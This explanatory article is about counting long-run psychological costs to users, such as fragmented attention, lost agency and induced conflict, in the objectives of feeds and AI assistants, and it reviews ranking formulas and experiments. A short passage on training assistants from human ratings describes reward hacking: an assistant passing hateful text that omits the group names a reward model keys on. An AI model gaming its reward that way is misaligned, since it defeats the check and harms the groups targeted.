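# Counting long-run psychological costs to users in the objectives of recommender systems and AI assistants

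## How do feeds and assistants choose, and what would it mean for them to count a cost?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a particular person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the stories on a news page. An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks for its user. Engineers build both to maximize a quantity called the objective. A feed's objective is based mostly on engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits. An assistant's objective is based largely on how much people approve of its answers.

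Engagement and approval are measurable proxies for how much good a product does, which is harder to measure. But people click on headlines that disappoint them and scroll for longer than they meant to. Some of the costs are psychological and slow to appear, such as fragmented attention, a weaker hold on one's own aims, and worse relations with other people. Researchers have proposed including such costs in the objective, so that a system scores lower when it causes them. How that would work depends on how these systems choose what to show or say.

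### How a feed ranks posts

Recommenders in the mid-1990s asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, which sorted posts on the discussion network Usenet, let readers rate each post with one keystroke and predicted which others they would rate highly. Designers found it hard to get people to rate everything they read, so they turned to behaviour, which users supply without extra effort. This history comes from *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop it held with researchers, journalists and platform managers.

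*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design whose features many current systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search then narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items go to the top. Many systems finish by comparing the items with one another, for instance to stop one topic from filling the screen.

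Most of the personal tailoring happens in the scoring. For each candidate the model predicts how likely the user is to respond in each of several ways. The system multiplies every prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ might be the predicted probability of a like, and w₁ the number of points that the designers attach to one. Take two posts and three responses, with figures invented for the purpose:

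| | Like | Reply | "Show me less" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 10 | −20 | |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| A brother-in-law's jibe about an election | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The jibe ranks first. The user is three times as likely to like the photo, but the jibe is four times as likely to draw a reply, and a reply carries ten times the weight of a like. Halving the weight on replies to 5 puts the photo first, with a score of 0.30 to the jibe's 0.10, though nothing about the posts or the user has changed.

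Outsiders saw real weights in March 2023, when Twitter published much of its ranking code. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the core was a sum of this kind, and that no major platform had published its formula before. Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because they needed frequent adjustment.

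The site is now called X, and the code that the company xAI released in 2026 keeps the same core. Its documentation, *X algorithm*, describes a final score that is a weighted combination of predicted engagements. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists predictions of whether the user will reply, repost, spend time on the post, mark it "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. The last four have negative weights.

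The weights apply to predicted probabilities, so their size alone can be misleading. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a third-party reading of the code made with the help of AI, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. The exact figures may be off, but a report's weight has to be large to matter because reports are very rare. With these weights, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.023 points, about as much as a 5 percent chance of a like adds.

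So the arithmetic for counting a cost already exists, but the negative terms record only immediate rejection. Someone who enjoys a quarrel on Friday and regrets it on Sunday never presses a button to reject it, so the system records only Friday's reply.

### How ratings shape an assistant

An assistant composes an answer instead of picking one from a pool, so its objective shapes its answers mainly through training. A company first trains a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing. It then gathers human judgments, commonly by having the model write two answers to the same request and asking a rater to pick the better one. Engineers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number.

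Developers fit the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. If two answers score 2 and 1, the usual formula gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent, of being preferred. In the last stage, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

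Training assistants on human ratings has known weaknesses. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report mainly from Google researchers, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) note that developers tend to rely on crowdsourced judgments, that raters' backgrounds influence what they approve of, and that developers often merge disagreements into one supposedly correct answer. An assistant can also learn to exploit gaps in the reward model during training. For example, if the reward model has learned to recognise hate speech by the names of targeted groups, an assistant can score well with hateful text that omits those names.

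Engagement data at least comes from the person affected by what the system shows. A rater often judges a single one of an assistant's answers on someone else's behalf, and can't see how that person is doing months later.

### Three costs

Attention fragmentation is the breaking of intended activity into shorter stretches by interruptions and switching. For example, someone who sits down at nine to write a job application may have only two paragraphs by ten because they answered three notifications and watched part of a video that one of them led to. Total screen time measures fragmentation poorly, since a person can spend two unbroken hours on a film they meant to watch. Gabriel and colleagues link the problem to competition between apps for the same attention, which makes it harder for any one app to sustain healthier incentives. Partnership on AI also observes that most recommenders score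 items one at a time. This method is poorly suited to fragmentation, which happens across a series of items and interruptions.

Agency is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them. A student might ask an assistant which course to take, then how to answer a friend, then what to do with a free weekend, and by spring no longer form a view on such things before asking. Feeds can weaken agency in a different way. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) observes that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often have passive interfaces, such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically.

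People may feel a loss of agency, show it in their behaviour, or both. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues distinguish agency, which concerns the rest of a person's life, from control over the recommender. They cite experiments in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied. In other research, users did not notice the large effects of controls that worked.

Induced conflict is hostility or estrangement between people that a system's choices cause or increase. In the example of the brother-in-law's jibe, the ranking puts the jibe at the top because the user is likely to reply. The user does, the exchange turns nasty, and the two households spend the holidays apart. Disagreement alone does not count as induced conflict, and neither does a quarrel that would have happened anyway. Only the conflict that the ranking added counts, and that is hard to establish for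 any one family.

### Who bears them

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who make or use a product. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, gives the example of a navigation system that sends cars down a once-quiet street where residents may never have installed the system. An internality is a later cost of a person's own choice that they did not weigh when making it. As an old example, Stray quotes economic research on people with incomplete control over their behaviour, who watch more television than they think is best for them.

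A loss that people bring on themselves is an internality only if they did not weigh it when choosing, so someone who knowingly gives up a productive evening for a funny one has not suffered an internality.

Fragmentation and lost agency are mainly internalities, meaning that most of the cost falls on the user. For example, an applicant misses a deadline, or a student loses the habit of deciding. Other people bear some of the cost, such as a colleague who waits for a late draft or a child whose parent keeps glancing at a phone.

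Harm from conflict can spread beyond the user. The user who replied may regret it, which is an internality. The grandmother who was going to host the holiday has no social media account, so her loss is clearly an externality. The brother-in-law doesn't fit either definition well, since he uses the product but chose neither the ranking nor the reply. As a much larger example, Stray and colleagues cite Myanmar, where human rights abuses accompanied the military's social media campaign of hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority. People could be targets whether or not they had an account. Stray and colleagues do not claim that ranking caused the abuses.

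This difference affects who can supply the missing information. If a cost is an internality, a user bears it, and the company can in principle ask them later whether the time was well spent. But a perfectly satisfied user may be causing trouble for someone else, and a survey of users will not reveal it. Better settings will not solve this problem either. Stray argues that individually good choices do not add up to good outcomes for a community, and that most people will leave the defaults alone anyway. The workshop participants who ran recommenders said that one or two percent of users adjust a control.

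### Inside the objective and outside it

Counting a cost means adding a cost term to the objective, which lowers the score when the system predicts harm. Suppose a fourth model could predict the chance that a post will lead to a falling-out that the user reports a week later, and it gives 0.002 for the holiday photo and 0.06 for the jibe. If this prediction has a weight of −5, the photo's score drops from 0.40 to 0.39 and the jibe's from 0.50 to 0.20, so the photo now comes first. The jibe remains available and might still appear on a day when the other posts score lower. Deciding where the predictions would come from and who would set the weight is much harder than the arithmetic.

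Platforms have other tools, and most of them leave the sum as it was:

- A warning or a reminder to take a break gives the user information. The posts behind it stay in the same order.
- A time limit shortens the session. Within the permitted half hour, the feed still shows whatever scores highest on engagement.
- A content rule removes an item before ranking begins. Whatever passes the rule competes on equal terms, so a post just inside the line loses nothing for being close to it.

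Outside measures can still be useful. Stray and colleagues report research in which people who could set limits on their future screen time later used social media less. A rule is also easier to state than a cost term, and some material should not appear however many replies it would attract. A cost term needs a prediction and a weight, and either can be wrong. Its advantage is that it affects every choice the system makes, including choices about the many posts that no rule would cover.

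In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues distinguish three points at which designers can intervene. They can add a goal during training, track a measure and favour product changes that improve it, or add, remove and reorder items as the feed goes out. Tracking a measure at launch doesn't change any formula, but it affects which formulas the company keeps. Stray's 2020 paper treats this as optimisation too, carried out by managers. By that standard, a company can count a cost by including it in a product team's target, even if the ranking code leaves it out.

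### Where the proposal came from

Stray, then a researcher at the Partnership on AI, sketched the idea in April 2020 in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* and developed it in the paper on community well-being that November. Others had already called for recommenders that reduce addiction or polarisation. Stray tied such aims to the well-being measures that governments use, such as life satisfaction. He proposed involving the affected community, choosing a measure with its members, making that measure a target for managers or the algorithm, then checking the outcome and adapting. He cited Facebook and YouTube, which had both added survey-based measures to their objectives, but he found no public evaluation of the results and no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to benefit.

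The 2021 paper covered more cases and criticized existing practice more strongly. It argued that companies dealt with problems one at a time, often after they had spread, and that fixing one could cause another. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The paper called for giving users a say from the start, and suggested asking them to look back over a month of recommendations and judge whether the result matched their goals.

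By 2022 the group had grown to include researchers from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Their synthesis called long-term well-being "a major open problem" for recommender systems and split it into three tasks: defining well-being to suit the context, measuring it in a running product, and optimising for results that take months or years to arrive. The third task is hard for a ranking method that learns from what users do in the next few seconds.

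In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues considered the same question for assistants. They held that an assistant should not harm its user's well-being, but took no position on whether it should try to improve it. They also thought that an assistant, like a feed, may serve people's immediate wishes at the expense of their long-term well-being if it learns only from what they choose in the moment. They considered this especially likely where a company earns more from products that people like and use than from products that do them good.

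## Why is it not enough to give people what they keep using?

Engineers who rank a feed by engagement assume that people want what they keep using. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, an economist can infer, without asking, that the shopper prefers apples. The approach appeals to companies because people often describe their own tastes badly, and because the company doesn't have to decide what is good for anyone.

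Inferring what people want from what they keep using fails when they choose things they would rather not have chosen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone moves it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but the host can't distinguish the two cases by how much was eaten.

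Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company in the host's position. They assumed that the company wants only to benefit its users, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from the inference, and a change of motive would not fix it.

### Two selves and one feed

The model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

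- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that impulse carries the user straight on to the next item.

A session has two parts. During the first, the reflective self is glad to be there, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. This part ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six with a die. After that the user gains nothing more from the feed but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives:

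expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user away and both quantities are zero. Now let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and let the feed become steadily more compulsive:

| p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
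| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user stops coming) |

The user wants ten items on average in every row, but the company can see only the middle column. Each step towards a more compulsive feed lengthens the sessions, so every test looks like a success until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p varies, sessions are longest at the value that leaves the user with no benefit.

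### Why session records cannot tell better from more compulsive

Suppose a company changes its feed and the average session grows from 10 items to 14. It may have raised p to 0.8, which cuts the user's benefit from 5 to 1. Or it may have found material that interests the reflective self for longer. If p is zero and q is about 0.93, sessions also average 14 items, but the user's benefit rises to 7.

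Studying the full distribution of session lengths doesn't solve the problem, because swapping the values of p and q can change the benefit without changing that distribution. For example, when v = 3, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives sessions that average 14 items and a benefit of 16. With the two values swapped, sessions still average 14 items, but the benefit is 1.

Session length can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nothing is compulsive. If v rises from 1.5 to 2 in the original example, the user's benefit doubles from 5 to 10, but sessions stay the same length. A company can also lengthen sessions by padding them, for instance by offering a string of instructional videos where one short video would do. If padding raises q to 0.95 and lowers v to 1.2, the session grows to 20 items but the benefit falls to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can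 differ from the most beneficial only by being more compulsive or by holding people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

A feed should sometimes appeal to impulse, because the items that hook people are often the ones they enjoy. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user's benefit then peaks at roughly 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and a session lasts 12 items. This is nearly twice the benefit of a feed with no pull. At higher values of p the benefit falls, and the longest sessions, of about 24 items, again give the user no benefit.

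To tell these cases apart, a company needs information besides session length. It could ask people how much they had meant to watch. If they wanted 10 items and saw 14, the overrun is 4 and p must be 0.8. It could also suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately, because a pause gives the reflective self a chance to act. Survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn where engagement is a trustworthy guide. They warn against simply minimizing regretted time, because people who never open the app have no regretted time.

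The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Items are independent of one another and equally good on average, and the feed doesn't adapt during a session. The user's tastes never change. The reflective self knows roughly what a visit will be worth and has full control over whether to make one, although in reality people sometimes open an app without deciding to. In the basic version, the reflective self's interest stops all at once, but a version in which it fades gradually gives much the same results. The model also leaves out habit, by which use today increases the urge to use tomorrow. It shows how a well-meaning company could go wrong, but measuring how much of people's use is unwanted requires data from real people.

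### What people do when they can tie their own hands

The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran between March and July 2020 and reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who stayed to the end. An app recorded what was on each person's screen. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for a total of 153 minutes a day on average.

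Allcott and colleagues assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of the participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps during one three-week period. Six in ten received a tool for setting daily time limits on any app, with no payment for using it. Changes to the limits took effect the next day.

Over twelve weeks, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16 percent) less than those without it. In the final three weeks, 78 percent still had limits tight enough to restrict their earlier level of use. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with revealed preference, because the same people chose both to scroll and to limit their scrolling. Someone who wanted every minute they spent scrolling would have no reason to pay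 for a tool that took some of those minutes away.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues interpret this persistence as habit. Participants predicted it quite accurately, but they barely cut back in advance to make the paid weeks easier. People without either treatment also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent average.

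Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because use is habit-forming, so each unplanned half hour increases the desire to use the apps the next day. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still put the share at about one-third, based on the same experiment.

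On this estimate, most use is not a lapse of self-control. Before the treatments began, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said too much, and on average they wanted to cut back by about a third. A company that ignored engagement altogether would lose information about a great deal of use that people endorse. But unwanted use can do disproportionate damage even when it is a minority of total use. In the worked example with p = 0.8, the overrun is 29 percent of the session but wipes out four-fifths of the benefit.

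The experiment found less evidence that cutting back makes people happier. Both groups reported less mindless use, and said they less often lost sleep to their phones or stayed on them longer than intended. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Allcott and colleagues detected no change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had an even smaller effect on the index, which could easily have been due to chance.

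The 31 percent figure also may not apply to everyone. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, when most of them were using their phones more than usual. The surveys helped them set limits that matched their own ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect that a tool offered without such help would have less effect. Participants spent roughly half of the time freed by the limits on other apps on the same phone. The experiment changed people's incentives and tools but not their feeds, so it can't show how much of the unwanted use was due to ranking and how much to friends, boredom or having a phone at hand.

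### Would counting return visits solve the problem?

A company might reply that it should measure whether people come back instead of how many minutes they spend. Someone who feels cheated by an evening of scrolling would presumably open the app less often, and a business that depends on returning customers has good reason to notice.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this reply. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit, a return shows that visits are worth something to the user, but not how much. In the example, the user returns just as dependably when p is 0.8 as when it is zero, even though the benefit at 0.8 is only a fifth as large. Return visits are more informative across a large population, because people differ in how much their time is worth elsewhere. Someone whose time elsewhere is worth 1.2 per item quits once p passes about 0.71, well before the user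 whose time is worth 1. A company that sees longer sessions but fewer visitors should therefore suspect that its feed has become more compulsive.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to get more out of return visits by looking at their timing. The four researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that each visit temporarily makes another more likely, for two reasons. One is the lingering pull of instant gratification, which fades quickly. The other is that the visit was useful, and this effect fades slowly. For a past visit that took place s units of time ago, the boost to the current rate of visits is:

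a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

a₁ depends on how compulsive the content of that visit was for this user, and a₂ on how useful it was. The rates b₁ and b₂ set how fast each effect fades, and b₁ is larger. With the researchers' usual values, 4 and 1, less than 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains after one unit of time, compared with 37 percent of the useful one. The system works out which kinds of content still bring a person back after the impulsive effect has faded, and ranks content on that basis. The 2024 paper *Recommendation and Temptation* builds a recommender around a similar division, between temptation and enrichment.

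Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, enough data will separate the effects of useful content from those of compulsive content. In simulations, their method gave users the highest benefit possible. Ranking by engagement gave almost half of that once what was compulsive differed even slightly from what was useful. But the simulated users followed the rules that the method assumes, so the simulations tested whether the statistics work, not whether real people behave that way. When the researchers made the two effects fade at the same rate, the method could no longer distinguish useful content from compulsive content.

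The *Digital Addiction* results suggest that real people may be closer to that unfavourable case. About a third of the bonus's effect survived into the three weeks after the payments ended, and about a fifth into the three weeks after that. If past use alone can keep people coming back for weeks, a slow-fading effect is not a reliable sign of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues do not model long-term addiction, and they accept that someone might keep returning without meeting their long-term goals. They still expect their method to do better than engagement on average, because other research has found that people tend to stay with services they find useful. They also caution against maximizing the number of daily users, since a feed could raise that number by making each session compulsive enough to trigger the next.

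A recent system at Pinterest, a platform where people browse and save images, shows what optimizing for the long term can mean in practice. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) accept that chasing immediate engagement can hurt users in the long run. Their ideal objective is whether a user returns and remains active within a set period. Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicts them.

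They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which of them would go on to use it on at least three days in each of two later weeks. About 4 percent did. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, while skimming many topics predicted the opposite once the team allowed for how much each person had seen. The team turned these patterns into three additions to the ranking:

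- A reward for content that leads to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session.
- A penalty for Pins that people open and abandon within a second or less without doing anything further.
- A reward for content outside a person's established interests that they nevertheless engage with.

The penalty is close to a cost term in which the predicted harm is disappointment. In a month-long test, it reduced unsuccessful sessions by 0.4 percent, and people hid and reported fewer Pins. They also spent 0.35 percent more time on Pinterest. An earlier version used the same one-second threshold for everyone and caused less regular users to return less often, which the team corrected. These results are all consistent with Pinterest having become a better product.

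The evidence from Pinterest is equally consistent with more compulsive use. The team judged its changes by time spent, by the numbers of daily, weekly and monthly users, and by "successful" sessions, those with at least one action such as a save, a search or a click. Its outcome measures did not include asking people whether they were satisfied or had stayed longer than they meant to. Wang and colleagues also report that people return sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, with a median difference of about 2.2 hours. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, which could arise either because people enjoy Pinterest or because they can't leave it alone.

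Counting return visits picks up the psychological costs that drive people away, which is a clear advantage over counting clicks. But some costs make people return more often. A user who has quarrelled with his brother-in-law under a post may open the app six times the next day to check for a reply, and each visit would count in the feed's favour.

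## How can attention fragmentation be measured and priced?

A user who opens an app six times in a day to check on a quarrel may spend only a few minutes there. If each visit interrupts something else, those minutes understate the loss. To count that loss in an objective, a company would first have to measure and price it.

People use the word "attention" for several things that can change separately. A hotel receptionist may switch tasks hundreds of times a day, pick each one up again within seconds, and still read for two hours that evening. Each aspect of attention has its own usual measure, and each measure leaves something out:

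| What changes | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often a person switches | Device logs of notifications, unlocks and changes of app | Whether the person wanted to switch, and switches that happen away from the device |
| How long they take to resume | Time until the next action on the interrupted task | Mistakes after the return, and tasks they never return to |
| Capacity for sustained attention | A short laboratory task | Performance over a working day |
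| How distracted they feel | Questionnaires and diaries | Lapses they don't notice; expectations also affect the answers |

### From switching to resuming

Logs are the best record of switching, because *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* calls people's own estimates of their phone use "notoriously unreliable". *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which a notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. How many notifications people received and how often they checked their phones predicted this disruption better than total screen time did.

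To measure how long people take to return to a task, researchers must decide what counts as returning. *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (2023) describes a test in which people had to switch tasks while filling in an order list for food and drink. The researchers counted a person as back once they reopened a page that the list still required, or added an item or note to the task. Over 153 switches, people with a sidebar that organised their material by task resumed about 40 percent faster than a control group. Resumption time therefore depends partly on how easily people can find their place again. But this measure also counts people as back when they have reopened the right page and not yet started thinking about the task again.

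Estimates of the time lost to an interruption range from seven seconds to nearly 25 minutes. ScienceAlert repeats the popular claim that getting back on track can take close to 25 minutes. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, cite research that puts the average at more than sixty notifications a day. At seven seconds each, sixty notifications would take up seven minutes of concentration. At 25 minutes each, they would take up 25 hours, so the popular figure can't apply to every notification. It may fit the occasional interruption that leads to a string of other activities. Seven seconds may be too low, because people can return to a task quickly but do it less well. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of only 2.8 seconds increased errors.

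### Forgetting what one meant to do

People never resume some interrupted tasks because they forget them. This is a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember a planned action at the right moment, such as taking a pill after lunch.

*Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 60 young adults in Germany remembered an instruction after a break. Participants judged whether strings of letters were real words, and had to press a different key whenever one of three colour words appeared. Halfway through, they spent ten minutes resting, scrolling through Twitter, watching one YouTube video or watching TikTok. Accuracy on the colour words fell from 80 to 49 percent after TikTok and did not drop significantly after any other break. The ordinary word judgments stayed accurate in every group, so the TikTok group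 could still do the main task but often forgot the extra instruction.

Each group had only 15 people. The researchers also assigned participants either to rest or to the app they already used most, so the TikTok group may have differed from the others beforehand. *Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) came closer to isolating the cause by varying how freely 45 participants could switch between short videos. Memory for intentions got worse after unlimited switching and improved after limited switching. This points to the pace of switching as the cause, though the groups were again very small.

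A larger experiment found a smaller effect. Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, had Chinese students watch either short or long videos for 40 minutes. Among the 106 students they analysed, those who watched short videos remembered the planned action 47 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who watched long ones. Zhai and colleagues had expected short videos to impair memory only when the cue was hard to notice, but the impairment was similar when the cue was easy to notice.

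In a second experiment, 64 students had to remember one cue word instead of two. The scores were 51 and 60 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a single cue protects against the effect, but the evidence is weak, because a drop in the gap from 15 points to 9 is well within the range of chance for groups of this size. They did not publish their planned analysis of the first experiment in advance. In both experiments they excluded students who completely forgot the planned action, which removed some of the failures they were trying to count.

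Participants in these experiments took the memory test soon after watching, so the results suggest that rapid switching temporarily impairs memory. They don't show whether people's attention deteriorates over months or years.

### Does the capacity to concentrate decline?

Much of the evidence on lasting decline in attention is correlational. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites a review of 71 studies, with 98,299 participants in total, in which people who watched more short videos had poorer attention. The correlation was −0.38, which leaves about 86 percent of the variation in attention unexplained. The correlation could also arise because people who find it hard to concentrate prefer short videos.

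In the most informative experiment, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Half agreed to block all mobile internet for two weeks while the other half waited, and then the groups swapped. Calls, texts and internet access on computers still worked. In the group that went first, daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161.

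To measure sustained attention, participants did a five-minute task in which pictures of cities and mountains faded into one another. They had to press a key for each city, which appeared nine times in ten, and hold back for each mountain. The score, called d-prime, compares correct presses with mistaken ones:

d-prime = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve. In the group that went first, the average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block. For someone who pressed for 98 percent of the cities both times, that rise would mean wrongly pressing for about 20 percent of the mountains, down from 24 percent. The waiting group's score barely moved until its own turn, when it rose from 2.81 to 3.00.

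Castelo and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.24 and 0.28, so the average change was about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes. They compare the gain to reversing ten years of age-related decline, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But 41 percent of the group that went first did not improve.

The same trial shows why questionnaire results need careful interpretation. On a six-point scale of attention lapses, scores for people with the block fell from 3.50 to 2.68. That is a standardised effect of 0.79, more than three times the effect on the task. The waiting group also reported fewer lapses, although their phones still worked normally and their task scores had not improved. Taking part in a study about phones, or answering the questions again, seems to have changed how people rated themselves.

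Other features of the trial limit what it can show about feeds. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis included people who did not comply, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Only 244 people had complete attention scores. Most participants already wanted to use their phones less, and they knew what the study was about. The block also removed email, news and shopping along with social media, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding a ranked feed. And an improvement over two weeks doesn't prove that attention had declined earlier, because people may simply concentrate better while a distraction is gone.

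A well-known experiment found that a phone on the desk reduces mental capacity even when unused, but Pileggi, Manara and colleagues write in *Smartphone and Cognitive Processes* that most attempts to replicate this "brain drain" have found no effect. Castelo and colleagues cite pooled analyses that still find a small one. A company that wanted to price interruptions would do better to start with the alerts it sends than with the phone's presence.

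### Changing when alerts arrive

Fitz and colleagues tested whether better-timed notifications would help. They recruited smartphone owners in India through an online labour market and followed them for a normal week and two experimental weeks. An app delivered notifications as usual, in a batch every hour, in three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages. The analysis covered the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys.

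People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. Delivering every notification in batches can therefore be better for attention than delivering none.

These results are less certain than the ones on blocking the internet. With about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. The participants knew their schedule had changed, and the benefits were self-reported. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, the team's summary, acknowledges that the team took no objective measures of learning or memory. The published abstract lists both higher and lower productivity among the effects of batching, while the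 summary reports that productivity rose.

### Putting a price on an interruption

Three batches a day is a crude schedule, since it delays a call for help as long as a discount code. Microsoft researchers had worked out a more discriminating rule in about 1999. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed that a computer should interrupt its user only when the expected cost of delay exceeds the expected cost of interruption. In a simplified form, the computer sends an alert now if:

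c × T > (p₁ × k₁) + (p₂ × k₂) + … + (pₙ × kₙ)

On the left, c is the expected cost of each minute of delay, and T is the expected number of minutes before the user would check for messages anyway. On the right, each p is the probability that the user is in a particular state, such as writing or browsing, and each k is the cost of interrupting them in that state.

In an invented example, an email arrives while a user is probably writing a job application. The system estimates a 20 percent chance that the email is urgent, in which case each minute of delay costs 40 cents, and an 80 percent chance that it is routine, in which case each minute costs 2.5 cents. The expected cost of delay is therefore 8 + 2 = 10 cents a minute. The user would probably check their email in 30 minutes anyway, so an immediate alert is worth $3.00. There is a 70 percent chance that the user is concentrating, when an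 interruption costs $5.00, and a 30 percent chance that they are browsing, when it costs 50 cents. The expected cost of interrupting is $3.50 + $0.15 = $3.65, which is more than the alert is worth, so the system waits.

Ten minutes later, the user stops typing. The chance that they are concentrating drops to 10 percent, and the expected cost of interrupting falls to $0.50 + $0.45 = $0.95. The alert is worth $2.00 because the user would not have looked for another 20 minutes, so the system sends it.

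The rule can also justify batching. If two such emails had arrived at the start, one alert covering both would have been worth $6.00. Horvitz and colleagues account for longer alerts being more distracting, but this one would have been worth sending even if the distraction had cost $4.00.

The prototypes estimated these quantities from the user's calendar, the active program, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound in the office. A classifier trained on about 1,500 sorted emails estimated urgency from clues such as the sender and phrases like "as soon as possible". Its estimates correlated at 0.9 with the scores one researcher gave 200 emails by hand. Many Microsoft employees tried a version that sorted email by urgency and could respond to a user's activity, but the version that applied the full rule was a research testbed. The tests showed that software could estimate the urgency of email,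 but they didn't measure whether users got more done or felt less interrupted.

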